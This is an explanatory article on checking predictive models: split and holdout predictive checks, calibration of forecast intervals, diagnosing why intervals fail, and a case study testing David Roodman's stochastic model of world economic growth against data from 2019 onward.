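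Many such p-values would look suspicious because they would bunch around 0.5. In the *divided split predictive check*, the analyst divides the data into k groups, runs a single split check within each, and tests the k p-values for uniformity with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. If their distribution stays away from uniform as k grows, the probability of rejection approaches one. But each group must be large enough for its p-value to be reliable. For well-behaved models, Li and Huggins suggest k just below the square root of the number of observations, or about 90 groups for 10,000 observations. They also advise against the divided check when the prior carries more than about 1% of the weight of the fitted data, and against the single check when it carries more than about 10%.

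The comparison of the checks uses 66 measurements of the speed of light that Simon Newcomb made in the nineteenth century. The model is a normal distribution, but a few of the measurements are very low. The table gives two-sided p-values, so a value near 1 means that the real statistic is near the centre of the replicates.

| Statistic | Posterior predictive | Single split | Divided split |
|---|---|---|---|
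| 5th percentile | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.592 |
| Mean | 0.996 | 0.608 | 0.533 |
| 95th percentile | 0.010 | 0.762 | 0.259 |
| Standard deviation | 0.944 | 0.000 | 0.239 |

The posterior predictive check can't detect a misfit in the mean or the standard deviation, because the model has a parameter for each, but it detects the misfit in both tails. The single split check detects the misfit in the standard deviation, although with so few extreme values the result may depend on which half they fall in. The divided check detects nothing, because its groups contain only about nine measurements each.

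Splitting the data does not always improve a check, even when more data are available. In one of Li and Huggins's simulations, measurements within each group had twice the variance the model assumed. The posterior predictive check detected this fault more often than any split check when it used a well-suited statistic, the average of the groups' 75th percentiles.

### Checking a time series

The theorems on holdout and split checks assume independent observations, so they do not apply to most trajectories. Li and Huggins nevertheless offer advice for time series, which depends on how the analyst will use the model. For medium- or long-term prediction, they suggest a single split in time, which they call *extrapolation*. For short-term prediction or the description of a fixed dataset, they suggest *interpolation*, in which the analyst divides the record into short blocks and withholds the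 end of each.

The choice of which observations to withhold can reverse the test's result. Li and Huggins fitted a regression to delays of flights leaving New York in 2013, using the month, the day of the week and the distance. Using the reciprocal of the average delay as the test statistic, they got p-values of 0.132 for the posterior predictive check and 0.626 for a single interpolated split, but 0.000 for extrapolation. With more than 300,000 flights, even a small error can produce a p-value that low. Flights on the same day also share the weather, so the average delay probably varies more from one half of the year to the next than the regression allows.

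A second example used daily births in the United States from 1969 to 1988. The model included a long-term trend and effects for the season, the day of the week and the day of the year. The test statistics were autocorrelations at lags of up to 30 days. At many lags, the posterior predictive check and the interpolated split did not reject the model, but the extrapolated split rejected it at every lag above zero. A model can therefore reproduce the autocorrelation of a series within the observed period but fail to predict it beyond that period.

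When the data are split once in time, the p-value is valid even if the observations are dependent, by the same reasoning as the lineup. If the model and its prior are correct, the real continuation is one more draw from the distribution of simulated continuations, so the p-value for a continuous statistic is uniform when averaged over the prior. This argument does not extend to the divided check, because the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test requires independent p-values, and those from neighbouring stretches of one history may be dependent.

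### Generative models

Some models, such as variational autoencoders (neural networks that generate images and other data), describe each observation through unobserved quantities called latent variables. Drawing these variables from the model's simple prior often produces unrealistic data, so practitioners increasingly draw them from the distribution the fitted model infers from real observations. Dutta and Moran (2026), in *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling*, adapt the holdout check to this procedure. They divide the data into three parts: one to fit the model, one to estimate the distribution of the latent variables, and one to compare with the simulated data.

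The *aggregated posterior predictive check* can be calibrated even if the original prior is wrong, as long as the latent variables can be inferred well enough from the data. The withheld part must also be small relative to the other two, because a large one would expose their estimation errors. For daily returns on two US share indices, the p-values were consistent with a uniform distribution when the latent variables came directly from the fitted model's inferences. For simulated heavy-tailed data, the p-values peaked at 0 and 1, which could be due to a fault in the generator or estimation error. The conditions for calibration must be verified separately for each model, and the theory again assumes independent observations.

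## What does a failed check reveal about the cause?

Very different faults can produce the same coverage. Suppose a forecaster issues 100 normal predictive distributions with nominal 90% intervals, and only 73 outcomes fall inside. Each of these faults would give an expected coverage of about 73%:

- The true standard deviation is 1.5 times the forecast one throughout.
- Every forecast is centred 1.03 standard deviations too low.
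- The forecasts are right for the first 80 outcomes. The series then jumps up by about 3.5 standard deviations, and the intervals contain only about 3.5% of the last 20 outcomes.

The table shows where the misses would fall on average.

| Fault | Below the interval | Above the interval | Among the first 80 | Among the last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals too narrow | 13.6 | 13.6 | 21.8 | 5.5 |
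| Forecasts centred too low | 0.4 | 26.9 | 21.8 | 5.5 |
| Upward break | 4.0 | 23.3 | 8.0 | 19.3 |

When intervals are too narrow, observations fall above and below them equally often. When most misses are above the interval, the forecasts may have been centred too low throughout, or the series may have shifted upward partway through the withheld period. Only a shift concentrates the misses at the end of the period. A PIT histogram shows how the misses divide between the two sides but not when they occurred, so the analyst should also plot them against time.

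These patterns are harder to interpret in a short series. If 5 of 20 outcomes miss and each miss is equally likely to fall on either side, all five will land on the same side 6% of the time.

### Follow-up comparisons

To test a suspected cause, the analyst changes one assumption, keeps the others and repeats the check.

| Suspected cause | Follow-up comparison | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
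| Chance | Apply the unchanged procedure to new outcomes | Coverage returns to the nominal level |
| Parameter uncertainty left out | Draw the parameters from their estimated uncertainty instead of fixing them | Coverage rises, usually most at long horizons |
| Wrong error distribution | Replace the normal quantiles with those of earlier forecast errors | Coverage improves at every nominal level |
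| Missing dynamics | Add earlier values, seasonal effects or changing volatility | The errors, or their sizes, are no longer predictable |
| Structural break | Allow for a shift, or refit the model to later data only | Coverage improves after the shift and changes little before it |
| Measurement error or revised data | Compare the same forecasts with a better measurement or another data release | Misses disappear although the forecasts are the same |

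Chance is the easiest cause to assess. If a test has a 4% false-alarm rate, like the earlier test of 20 intervals, an analyst who applies it to 25 series of correct forecasts should expect one failure. But correct 90% intervals miss 27 or more of 100 independent outcomes only about once in a million series.

Leaving out parameter uncertainty does the most harm when there are few data. *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation* (2026) gives an example from meta-analysis, which combines several studies to predict the true effect in a future one. Standard intervals leave out the uncertainty in the estimated variance between studies, so their coverage can be far below nominal. Similarly, if an analyst takes five independent measurements from a normal distribution and treats their sample variance as the true variance, a nominal 95%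 interval for the sixth measurement has only 88% coverage, even if it allows for the error in the sample mean.

Simulations can show how much coverage is lost by estimating parameters and how much by choosing a model. freerangestats.info's *Why time series forecasts prediction intervals aren't as good as we'd hope* (2016) describes a test on 10,000 series of 100 values, in which each change depended on the previous change and the previous shock. The author fitted models to the first 90 values and forecast the last 10. When the author specified the correct form of model and the software estimated only the parameters, coverage was just below the nominal 80% and 95%. When the software also chose the form, coverage was noticeably lower and fell further as the horizon grew.

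Ebrahim and El-Kotory (2026) made a similar comparison for point forecasts in *Foundation or Formula?*. On three simulated processes with 24 observations per series, automatic selection raised the average error by 10% to 14% compared with an "oracle" given the true form. The true form is unknown for real data, but an analyst can add a suspected missing term and see whether the errors become less predictable.

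Comparing coverage at several nominal levels helps distinguish an error distribution with the wrong shape from one with the wrong variance. If the true standard deviation is 1.5 times the forecast one, the 50% intervals cover only 35% of outcomes and the 99% intervals only 91%. If the variance is right but the forecast's tails are too light, the 50% intervals cover too many outcomes and the 99% intervals too few, as in the Student's t example.

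Chatfield describes a remedy that Williams and Goodman tried in 1971 on monthly numbers of business telephone lines. They made rolling-origin forecasts within the past data and built intervals from the quantiles of the errors. The errors looked more like a gamma distribution than a normal one. For positive, growing economic series with skewed errors, Chatfield suggests modelling the logarithm. A 95% interval for the logarithm keeps its 95% probability when its ends are converted back to the original units.

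Simulation can also isolate the effect of a structural break. *SynForecast* (Sprangers, Challu and colleagues, 2026) presents software that generates the same artificial series with and without a sudden change, so any difference in the forecast errors comes from the change. Real data provide only one history, so the analyst has to compare models instead.

*Directional-Shift Dirichlet ARMA Models for Compositional Time Series with Structural Break Intervention* (2026) makes such a comparison for data on shares that add up to one. The forecasts were for one month ahead in four regions between July 2020 and January 2021, while a break was under way. Nominal 80% intervals covered 53.6% of observations when the model ignored the break, 66.1% when it included a fixed shift and 79.6% when it included a gradual one. The two break models had almost the same point accuracy, so the gradual model's advantage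 probably came from better interval widths. But there were only 28 forecast origins, and one shock could have affected all four regions.

A break before the forecast origin can instead make intervals too wide. Ebrahim and El-Kotory simulated series whose level jumped by ten noise standard deviations 70% of the way through the fitted data. For every classical method, such as exponential smoothing, the nominal 80% intervals covered between 97% and almost 100% of later outcomes, because the jump had inflated the estimated variance. Intervals that are far too wide are therefore a reason to look for a break in the fitted data.

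A break may change the size of the shocks without changing the average. After a shift in the average, the later misses fall mostly on one side of the forecast, but after a rise in variance they fall on both. Giacomini and Rossi's test for forecast failure compares the average in-sample loss, such as the squared error, with the average out-of-sample loss. *Tests for Forecast Instability and Forecast Failure* (2018) explains that such tests respond both to a changed relationship between the variables and to a rise in variance. For this reason, *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018), a survey, warns that a detected failure is not necessarily a reason to abandon the model.

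Breaks can also resemble missing dynamics. In a series with *long memory*, the effects of shocks fade so slowly that the series can stay above or below its average for very long periods. A shift in the average produces a similar pattern, and *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory* (2024) notes that breaks make it hard to tell true long memory from spurious long memory. Fitting both models to the same misses may not show which is right, because both may fit.

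Errors in the data can look like errors in the model. Suppose a forecast gives the right distribution for the true value, but the recorded value contains an independent error whose standard deviation is 1.12 times the forecast's. The recorded outcomes will then have 1.5 times the forecast's standard deviation, as if the forecast intervals were too narrow. For official statistics, the analyst can compare the same forecasts with several data releases, as Croushore and Stark did for output growth. An error in the last value before the forecast origin is especially harmful. In a random walk, it shifts every forecast from that origin by the size of the error, so the analyst should check whether the misses disappear when the origin moves by one period.

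### Why intervals tend to be too narrow

Some of these causes are much more common than others. The Hyndsight blog post *Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014) reports that nominal 95% intervals from exponential smoothing models may have only 71% to 87% coverage. It attributes this to the usual practice of counting only the random errors and ignoring uncertainty about the parameters, the choice of model and whether the process will continue unchanged.

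Chatfield (1993), in *Calculating Interval Forecasts*, had already discussed why intervals are too narrow, and he returned to the question in his 1998 chapter. There Chatfield lists five possible reasons:

1. The errors may not be normal, or outliers and mistakes in the data may distort them.
2. A forecast based on other variables may require forecasts of those variables too.
3. The analyst may have identified the wrong model.
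4. The parameters are only estimates.
5. The process may change, during the fitted period or afterwards.

Chatfield expects parameter uncertainty to matter less than the other problems unless the series is short, with fewer than about 50 observations. His main complaint is about how analysts choose a model. They search many models for the best fit, which admits that they do not know the right one, and he calls it illogical that they then calculate intervals as if they had known it from the start.

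He illustrates the size of this omission with David Draper's study of ten econometric models of the price of oil. The models used data up to 1980, and their forecasts for 1990 often differed greatly, yet none of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper estimated that about 20% of the total predictive variance came from uncertainty about the future given the selected model. An interval based on that part alone is √0.2, or 45%, as wide as it should be. If the full predictive distribution were normal and correctly centred, such an interval would contain the actual value 62% of the time instead of 95%.

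In another of Chatfield's examples, two models fitted the same series plausibly but gave very different intervals. One described the values as returning to a fixed average. The other described the changes in the series, which allowed the values to move away from any fixed average. Its intervals were much wider, and more realistic given a large late rise in the series. The difference in width was far greater than parameter uncertainty could explain.

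David Hendry and his co-authors put more weight on changes in the process. In *Modelling methodology and forecast failure* (2002), Clements and Hendry simulated several model-selection strategies and found little evidence that these caused significant overfitting. Economics Observatory describes the basic cause of forecast failure as a *location shift*, an unexpected change in the average value of the data after the forecast.

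The disagreement is partly about which failures need explaining. Clements and Hendry's candidate models included the one that generated the data, but in Draper's example possibly none of the models was right. Ignoring uncertainty about the choice of model can make intervals too narrow throughout a record, while a location shift produces a sudden run of misses on one side. An analyst can therefore look for each cause in the timing of the misses. Chatfield himself doubts that any method of computing intervals will succeed when the underlying structure changes suddenly.

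One remedy for model uncertainty is to combine the predictions of several models. *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging* (2025) aims to construct valid intervals for such combinations. But attempts to account for model uncertainty can overcorrect. *Post-model-selection prediction for GLM's* (2023) found that two of its methods for a broad class of regression models gave intervals too wide to be useful in small samples.

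### What a failure refutes

Even a decisive failure does not by itself show which assumption is false. The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in the early twentieth century that a hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. If the hypothesis and these assumptions together imply a result that does not occur, at least one of them is false, but in Duhem's words, "the experiment does not designate which one should be changed".

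The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* uses two failed predictions of Newton's theory to illustrate that a failure does not by itself reveal which assumption is wrong. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers kept the theory and gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets. Their calculations led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. When Mercury's orbit also disagreed with the theory, they proposed another planet, Vulcan, but it did not exist. General relativity later explained Mercury's motion.

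A failed check may mean that the model is wrong, or that another assumption is wrong, such as the accuracy of the data, the shape of the error distribution or the stability of the process. A check can also fail by chance when every assumption is true. Background knowledge can help identify the cause. Suppose an analyst thinks a model has a 90% chance of being right and the data, independently, an 80% chance. Suppose also that the check always fails if either is wrong, and fails 5% of the time if both are right. After a failure, the probability that the data are wrong rises from 20% to 63%, and the probability that the model is wrong rises from 10% to 32%. If a separate audit then shows that the data are right, the probability that the model is wrong rises to 69%.

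Gelman and Shalizi (2010) point out in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that testing assumptions separately is a standard answer to Duhem's problem. Their view of model checking draws on Deborah Mayo's idea of a *severe test*, which has a high probability of detecting an error if one is present. Checking the coverage of only 20 intervals is not a severe test, so passing it is weak evidence that the intervals are well calibrated.

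Gelman and Shalizi want to learn how a model fails, so they choose tests that are sensitive to errors that would undermine a particular conclusion. In a study of US elections, Gelman's group first assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the survey responses and the fitted curves showed that the effect differed between states. When the group let it vary in the model, they found a much larger voting gap between rich and poor people in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. An overall measure of fit could have revealed a problem, but it would not have shown that the income effect needed to vary by state.

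### Can a model that fails still be useful?

A model can describe a process well and still forecast it badly. Suppose a series has an average of 10. Each period, half of its deviation from that average disappears, and a random shock with a standard deviation of 1 is added. An analyst estimates all this correctly, but the average then shifts permanently to 15 and the model keeps predicting a return towards 10. Once the series has settled around 15, the forecasts are 2.5 too low on average, and the nominal 90% intervals contain only 20% of observations. The root-mean-square error rises from 1 to 2.7. Forecasting no change would give an error of about 1.15 both before the shift and after the series has settled.

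The no-change forecast is now much better, although it leaves out how quickly deviations fade, which the failed model still describes correctly. Castle and Hendry argue from cases like this, in *On not evaluating economic models by forecast outcomes*, that a valid model can forecast badly and a poor one can forecast well. Clements and Hendry (2005), in *Evaluating a Model by Forecast Performance*, apply the same reasoning to success, criticising an earlier study for treating a model's good forecasts as support for the economic theory behind it, which explains unemployment through wages.

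The meaning of a failed check depends on how the model is used. Hendry and Mizon (2012) hold that policy advice requires an understanding of the economy, but accurate forecasts may not. Castle, Hendry and Martinez (2016), in *Policy Analysis, Forediction, and Forecast Failure*, add that official forecasts usually come with a narrative about what will happen and why. A forecast failure does not necessarily invalidate the model, but it almost inevitably discredits the narrative and any policy based on it.

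Gelman and Shalizi also accept that a false model can be useful if it resembles the source of the data closely enough in the respects that matter. But a failed forecast still counts against a model whose purpose is forecasting. Someone who relied on the 90% intervals in the example would have been badly misled, however well the model described the fading of shocks. An analyst who wants to defend a model on other grounds should test it on those grounds, for example by checking whether deviations from the new average also halve each period.

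### Explaining a failure afterwards

Once the outcomes are known, an analyst can easily explain away the misses by adding a break at the date when they began or discarding an awkward observation as an outlier. The philosopher Imre Lakatos distinguished changes that develop a theory from ad hoc ones that only protect it from the data. Proposing the planet Vulcan to explain Mercury's orbit might have looked as reasonable as proposing Neptune to explain Uranus's, until astronomers failed to find Vulcan.

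Searching for the worst stretch of a record also exaggerates the evidence for a break. If an analyst picks ten forecasts in advance, correct 90% intervals will miss at least four of the ten outcomes only 1.3% of the time. But if the analyst divides 100 forecasts into ten blocks of ten and picks the worst block, it will have at least four misses 12% of the time.

Analysts can guard against a mistaken explanation by committing to it before testing it on a new withheld period. In the opening example, suppose one analyst attributes the late misses to a permanent upward shift and another to a temporary disturbance that has ended. The original intervals should contain about 3.5% of new outcomes if the shift is permanent and 90% if the disturbance has ended, so ten new outcomes would almost certainly distinguish the two. But ten outcomes would be weak evidence on whether the original intervals were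 simply too narrow. Seven or fewer would fall inside the intervals about 54% of the time if they were too narrow and their true coverage were 73%, and about 7% of the time if it were 90%.

The original test period has become a validation set, so it can't provide an independent test. If collecting new data would take decades, the analyst can use a final test period reserved at the start or a comparable series from another place.

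Recording expectations in advance makes it easier to recognise explanations added later. Ebrahim and El-Kotory fixed their methods and five hypotheses before producing any forecasts, and labelled the analyses they added later as departures from the plan. None of the five hypotheses held without qualification. For example, they had expected classical intervals to contain too few observations when volatility changed over time, but only one classical method's intervals did. Their plan did not specify which results would count against each hypothesis, so the verdicts still depended on judgment.

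## What did such checks show about a model of 12,000 years of economic growth?

In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), David Roodman applied several of these checks to a model of the world economy since 10,000 BCE. Roodman, who worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, finished the paper in June 2020 and posted it to a preprint archive in May 2026. He wanted to compare the common expectation that world growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century with how growth has changed over millennia.

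The model describes *gross world product* (GWP), the value of all goods and services the world produces in a year. In 1990 dollars, Roodman's series rises from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE to $73.6 trillion in 2019. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, while the earliest doublings probably took thousands of years, so no constant growth rate fits the whole record.

### An equation in which growth rises with output

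The simplest way to describe such acceleration is to set the growth rate to sYᴮ, where Y is output. If B is zero, the growth rate is constant. If B is positive, growth speeds up as output rises, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 2,000 years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that has now passed. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) notes that population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

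Roodman added random shocks:

dY = (sY¹⁺ᴮ + δY)dt + σ√(Y × Y¹⁺ᴮ) dW.

- dY is the change in GWP over a very short time dt.
- sY¹⁺ᴮ represents the output that people reinvest in producing more. Dividing it by Y gives its contribution to the growth rate, sYᴮ.
- δY is a gain or loss at a constant rate. A negative δ means that knowledge, equipment and other resources wear out.
- dW is a random shock with mean zero and variance dt, independent of earlier shocks.
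- σ√(Y × Y¹⁺ᴮ) sets the size of the shocks. As a share of output, it equals σY raised to the power B/2, so growth becomes more variable as output rises if B is positive.

A shock changes output, which changes later growth, so a plague or an early invention can affect output for centuries. Roodman chose the last term because it gives an exact formula for the predictive distribution at any later date. The model can therefore handle a gap of 5,000 years between observations as well as one of nine. But B controls both the acceleration and the size of the shocks, and Roodman warns that the model may therefore misestimate the randomness of economic history.

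### Where the data come from

The figure for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, an estimate of subsistence income. For population up to 1400, Roodman used a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. His figures for income per person come mainly from the economic historian Angus Maddison, whose estimates cover the years 1 and 1000 and various dates from 1500. To fill the gaps before 1500, Roodman assumed that income per person rose and fell with population. This assumption lowers average income from $551 in 1300 to $541 in 1400, although historians think incomes in Europe rose after the Black Death.

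He took margins of error from HYDE, a database of historical population and land use. They shrink from ±100% in 10,000 BCE to ±75% in the year 1, ±25% in 1700, ±5% in 1900 and ±1% in 2000. The fitting weights each observation by 1/(1 + 2h²), where h is the margin as a fraction, so the oldest observations count about a third as much as the newest.

Some economic historians think the early figures are too poor for such work. Timothy Guinnane, an economist at Yale, argues that results based on McEvedy and Jones's population estimates are unreliable, partly because the two often inferred a population's size from their view of its economy, which makes the estimates poor evidence about economic growth. The Asterisk magazine article *GDP* quotes Gregory Clark's verdict that Maddison's pre-1820 figures are "as real as the relics peddled around Europe in the Middle Ages".

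### The preferred fit

Roodman fitted the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameters that make the observed series most probable, with each value predicted from the one before. He first tested this method on histories simulated with B set to 0.552. The estimates had almost no bias and a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for the least-squares method used in earlier work. This test shows only that the method works if the model is right.

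He then fitted four versions of the real series. In two of them, he kept only one observation per decade after 1950, plus 2019, because short-term swings around a trend in the annual data might lower the estimate of B.

| Data | Observations | B | Median explosion year | Kolmogorov–Smirnov p-value | Serial correlation p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, annual after 1950 | 100 | 0.518 | 2060 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
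| From 1 million BCE, by decade after 1950 | 38 | 0.630 | 2041 | 0.488 | 0.003 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual after 1950 | 97 | 0.429 | 2073 | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| From 10,000 BCE, by decade after 1950 | 35 | 0.552 | 2047 | 0.489 | 0.007 |

"Explosion" means gross world product (GWP) reaches infinity in the model. Roodman mildly prefers the last version, partly because it starts after language evolved, which may have changed how innovation works. With B at 0.55, the growth rate doubles each time output rises about 3.5-fold. A likelihood-ratio test firmly rejected a version of the model without acceleration.

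The median explosion year is 2047, and the 95% confidence interval for that median extends 16 years either way. It is not a prediction interval for the date. If the parameters equal their best estimates, about 90% of paths starting from gross world product in 2019 explode between 2039 and 2059. Roodman does not expect infinite output, which would break the laws of physics. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard growth theory suggests, and considers artificial intelligence the most plausible cause of another great acceleration.

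The published parameters also imply how fast and how erratically output should grow at different levels.

| Year | GWP (billions of 1990 dollars) | Average growth per year | Standard deviation of one year's growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 1.6 | 0.02% | 0.5 points |
| 1700 | 397 | 0.4% | 2.4 points |
| 2019 | 73,640 | 7.1% | 10 points |

The last row does not resemble recent experience. In Roodman's data, annual growth stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% from 1951 to 2019.

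### Ten thousand simulated histories

Roodman first plotted twenty histories simulated from the preferred fit, all starting at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. Like the real series, they generally accelerated, with random setbacks. One exploded by 3000 BCE, while some had not by 5000 CE.

Roodman then simulated 10,000 histories, drawing new parameters for each one. The real series stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. In his essay, he called the model the best statistical representation of world economic history he had seen.

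The version starting in 1 million BCE with annual data after 1950 looked much worse. Under its best-fitting parameters, about 98% of histories never take off, and only one of the 99 plotted paths does. Roodman suggests that humanity may have been very lucky, and that only lucky histories contain people who study growth. He also suggests that the model may be substantially incomplete, which he says it surely is.

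### Two checks on the quantiles

Roodman also tested the preferred fit one observation at a time. He calculated each observation's PIT value under the distribution predicted from the previous one, then tested whether the 35 values were uniformly distributed and independent.

In the first check, Roodman used parameters fitted to the whole record. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did not reject uniformity (p = 0.489). But the test has little power with 35 observations, because it rejects at the 5% level only if the largest gap between the observed and uniform cumulative distributions exceeds about 0.22. Fitting the parameters to the same data also makes the values look more uniform. Both versions with annual data after 1950 failed the test, and Roodman acknowledges that the others may have passed only because they had fewer observations.

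The percentiles were not independent. The test for serial correlation gave a p-value of 0.007, and the plot showed long drifts. Under the published parameters, gross world product was at about the 65th percentile of its predictive distribution in 1820, the 74th in 1870 and the 99th in 1913. Its percentile then fell steadily from about the 96th in 1960 to below the 25th in 2019.

The second check was a rolling-origin evaluation with an expanding window. Roodman reported 14 results, for dates from 1600 to 2019. For the 1820 forecast, he fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated the following 120 years. Actual GWP in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulated values. The results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit included the fast growth up to the previous date. The four results from 1990 onwards were all low.

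The value for 1820, at the start of the industrial revolution, was much less extreme in the first check and looked almost ordinary. This is because the model's parameters had already been fitted to the growth that followed.

### Why the bands looked so good

The percentile bands did not reveal these failures because they are extremely wide by modern times. With the parameters at their best estimates, about 57% of histories starting in 10,000 BCE have exploded by 2019, so everything above roughly the 43rd percentile is infinite. The range from the 40th to the 60th percentile runs from a few trillion dollars to infinity, so the world economy could have been many times smaller or larger in 2019 and still fallen within it.

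Staying near the middle of a model's predicted range is not evidence of calibration. If the model is right, the real series should have only a 20% chance of being between the 40th and 60th percentiles at any given date. Roodman's series probably stayed there because he fitted the model to it. A path's position also changes slowly, so being near the median at 30 successive dates counts as far fewer than 30 independent successes.

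In the stepwise check, each forecast starts from the latest known GWP, which removes most of the accumulated uncertainty. For 1820, the model had to predict 120 years of growth instead of nearly 12,000, so an unusually fast century stood out. The bands can show whether a take-off at some point in history is plausible under the model, but they are nearly useless for judging its forecasts for the next few decades.

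### How surprising is the run in the nineteenth century?

If the stepwise forecasts are right, each result has a 10% chance of being above the 90th percentile, and three particular results in a row have a 0.1³, or 0.1%, chance of all being above it. Among 14 results, a run of three can start in 12 places, so the chance of at least one such run is at most 12 × 0.1%, or 1.2%. Allowing for overlapping runs lowers this to 1.1%.

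This figure overstates the evidence because Roodman noticed the pattern after seeing the results. Three results in a row below the 10th percentile would have looked just as striking, and counting that pattern too doubles the chance to about 2.2%. Two in a row above the 95th percentile, or a steady climb, might also have looked as striking, and counting those would raise the chance further.

The recent low results are even harder to assess without knowing how low they were. Among 14 independent results, there is a 62% chance that at least four in a row fall on the same side of the median.

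The charge of hindsight can be partly answered, because historians had long regarded the industrial revolution as a break, and Roodman ran the check partly to find out whether GWP in 1820 was surprisingly high. But that single result is weak evidence. Under the model, the chance of a value at or above the 95th percentile is 5%, or 10% if equally extreme low values count too. Roodman gives 1820 a p-value of about 0.1 in a comment on Ben Garfinkel's *Does economic history point toward a singularity*.

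The serial correlation in the first check is better evidence against the model. The test for it is standard, uses all 35 observations, and does not depend on picking out a particular century. In the same comment, Roodman explains that the test matters because any curve can fit any data if the errors can take any form, so a model is testable only if it restricts them. Errors that stay on one side for several observations in a row suggest that the model has the wrong structure.

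### A break, a missing variable or bad data?

One explanation for the drifts, which Roodman finds plausible, is that growth accelerates in episodes, such as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, rather than following one stable equation. He used his model to test whether those episodes could be random variation around a smooth acceleration, and concluded that they could not, at least within the model. Growth that comes in episodes could still accelerate further. The economist Robin Hanson, who described history as a series of faster and faster growth modes, extrapolated to a future mode in which output doubles within days.

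Another explanation is that GWP alone does not contain enough information. For most of history, extra output mainly supported a larger population, and more people produced more ideas. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Roodman's at Open Philanthropy, argued that this loop broke in about 1880, when fertility began to fall even as people grew richer. A model whose only variable is GWP cannot distinguish a doubling of population from a doubling of income per person, although the two may lead to very different growth.

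Roodman's fits to other series support this explanation. When he fitted the same equation to income per person, the median simulated history exploded in about 6800 BCE. Actual income per person barely changed for thousands of years and then rose rapidly, which the equation cannot reproduce. For population alone, the median explosion year moved to 2175, probably because of the worldwide fall in fertility. Roodman also built a model with several variables, including technology, population and capital, but he did not add random shocks to it, so it does not produce predictive distributions that he could check in the same way.

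Errors in the data could also explain part of the failure. If the 1700 figure is off by up to 25%, GWP could have risen by about 50% to 150% from 1700 to 1820, instead of the 87% in the series. The early data may be too smooth as well. GWP is $88.0 billion in the years 200, 400 and 500 because the population estimates for those years are identical. If the real economy fluctuated more, the fitted shocks may be too small, which would make later changes look more surprising than they should.

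Roodman tested how much such errors matter by changing the data and refitting the model. He multiplied every GWP figure by e⁻ʰ in one version and by eʰ in another, where h is again the HYDE margin. This divides or multiplies the oldest figures by about 2.7 but changes the newest by only about 1%.

| Change to the data | B | Median explosion year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.552 | 2047 |
| Early figures lowered | 0.492 | 2050 |
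| Early figures raised | 0.616 | 2043 |

He also tried a GWP series by the economist Brad De Long, which uses a different method to estimate early incomes. With both series ending in 2000, switching to De Long's lowered B from 0.595 to 0.517 and moved the median explosion year from 2031 to 2022.

These tests show that the estimated acceleration does not depend on the exact level of the early figures. They don't show whether the drifts would remain with better data, because Roodman reported their effect on the estimates but not on the quantile checks. Each multiplication also moves all the early figures in the same direction, so it cannot correct a series that is too smooth.

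Bad data are a less convincing explanation for the recent low results, since the margin of error is only about 1% by 2000. Poor ancient figures could still affect those forecasts through the parameters, but changing them by a factor of 2.7 did not remove the acceleration. A missing variable seems more likely, because the slowdown in population growth is well measured and the model cannot represent it. For the nineteenth century, the evidence does not show whether the cause was a break, a missing variable or errors in the earlier data.

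### The forecast of 7% growth in 2020

Davidson raised a simpler objection to using the model for forecasts. After fitting it to data up to 2019, he found that its median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%. World growth had averaged about 3.5% a year over the previous two decades, and the richest economies had grown by about 2%.

The equation produces this forecast because growth depends only on the level of output. Two worlds with the same GWP get the same forecast, even if one has been growing at 7% for decades and the other at 3%. GWP in 2019 was far above its average for the twentieth century, so the predicted growth rate was too.

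The model's early dates for rapid growth depend heavily on this starting error, a growth rate about twice the actual one. Davidson calculated that the model's median date for growth of 30% a year was 2043. When he adjusted the model to start from growth of 2%, the date moved to about 2110 or later, and starting from 3.5% moved it to about 2075. He warned that these adjustments might overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow.

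The forecasts had already changed as data came in. The median explosion year was 2031 with Roodman's preferred series ending in 2000 and 2047 with data up to 2019, so 19 more years of data moved the date 16 years later. The version using De Long's data to 2000 had a median of 2022, which has passed.

### World growth since 2019

Growth since 2019 provides a further test, because Roodman fitted the model before that growth happened. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes suitable figures, and Roodman used its growth rates to extend his own series after 2010.

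| Year | World growth |
|---|---|
| 2020 | −2.7% |
| 2021 | 6.6% |
| 2022 | 3.8% |
| 2023 | 3.5% |
| 2024 | 3.3% |
| 2025 | 3.5% |

The figures up to 2024 come from the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2025). The 2025 figure comes from the October 2026 edition, as reported in Chinese by 后 (2026) in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*. The IMF forecasts 3.1% growth for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), but the actual figure is not yet known.

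Together, these rates raised world output by about 19% in six years, or 3.0% a year. Growth of 7% a year would have raised it by 50%, and the model's median growth rate increases over time. The choice of measure does not explain the gap, because the rise is even smaller at market exchange rates, which give less weight to poorer countries. On that measure, the annual rates in the IMF's April *World Economic Outlook* (2026) compound to 16%.

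Growth never reached the forecast 7% in any year, even during the recovery in 2021. The pandemic explains the fall in 2020, but the model is supposed to allow for such shocks, and growth from 2023 to 2025 was still only about half the forecast.

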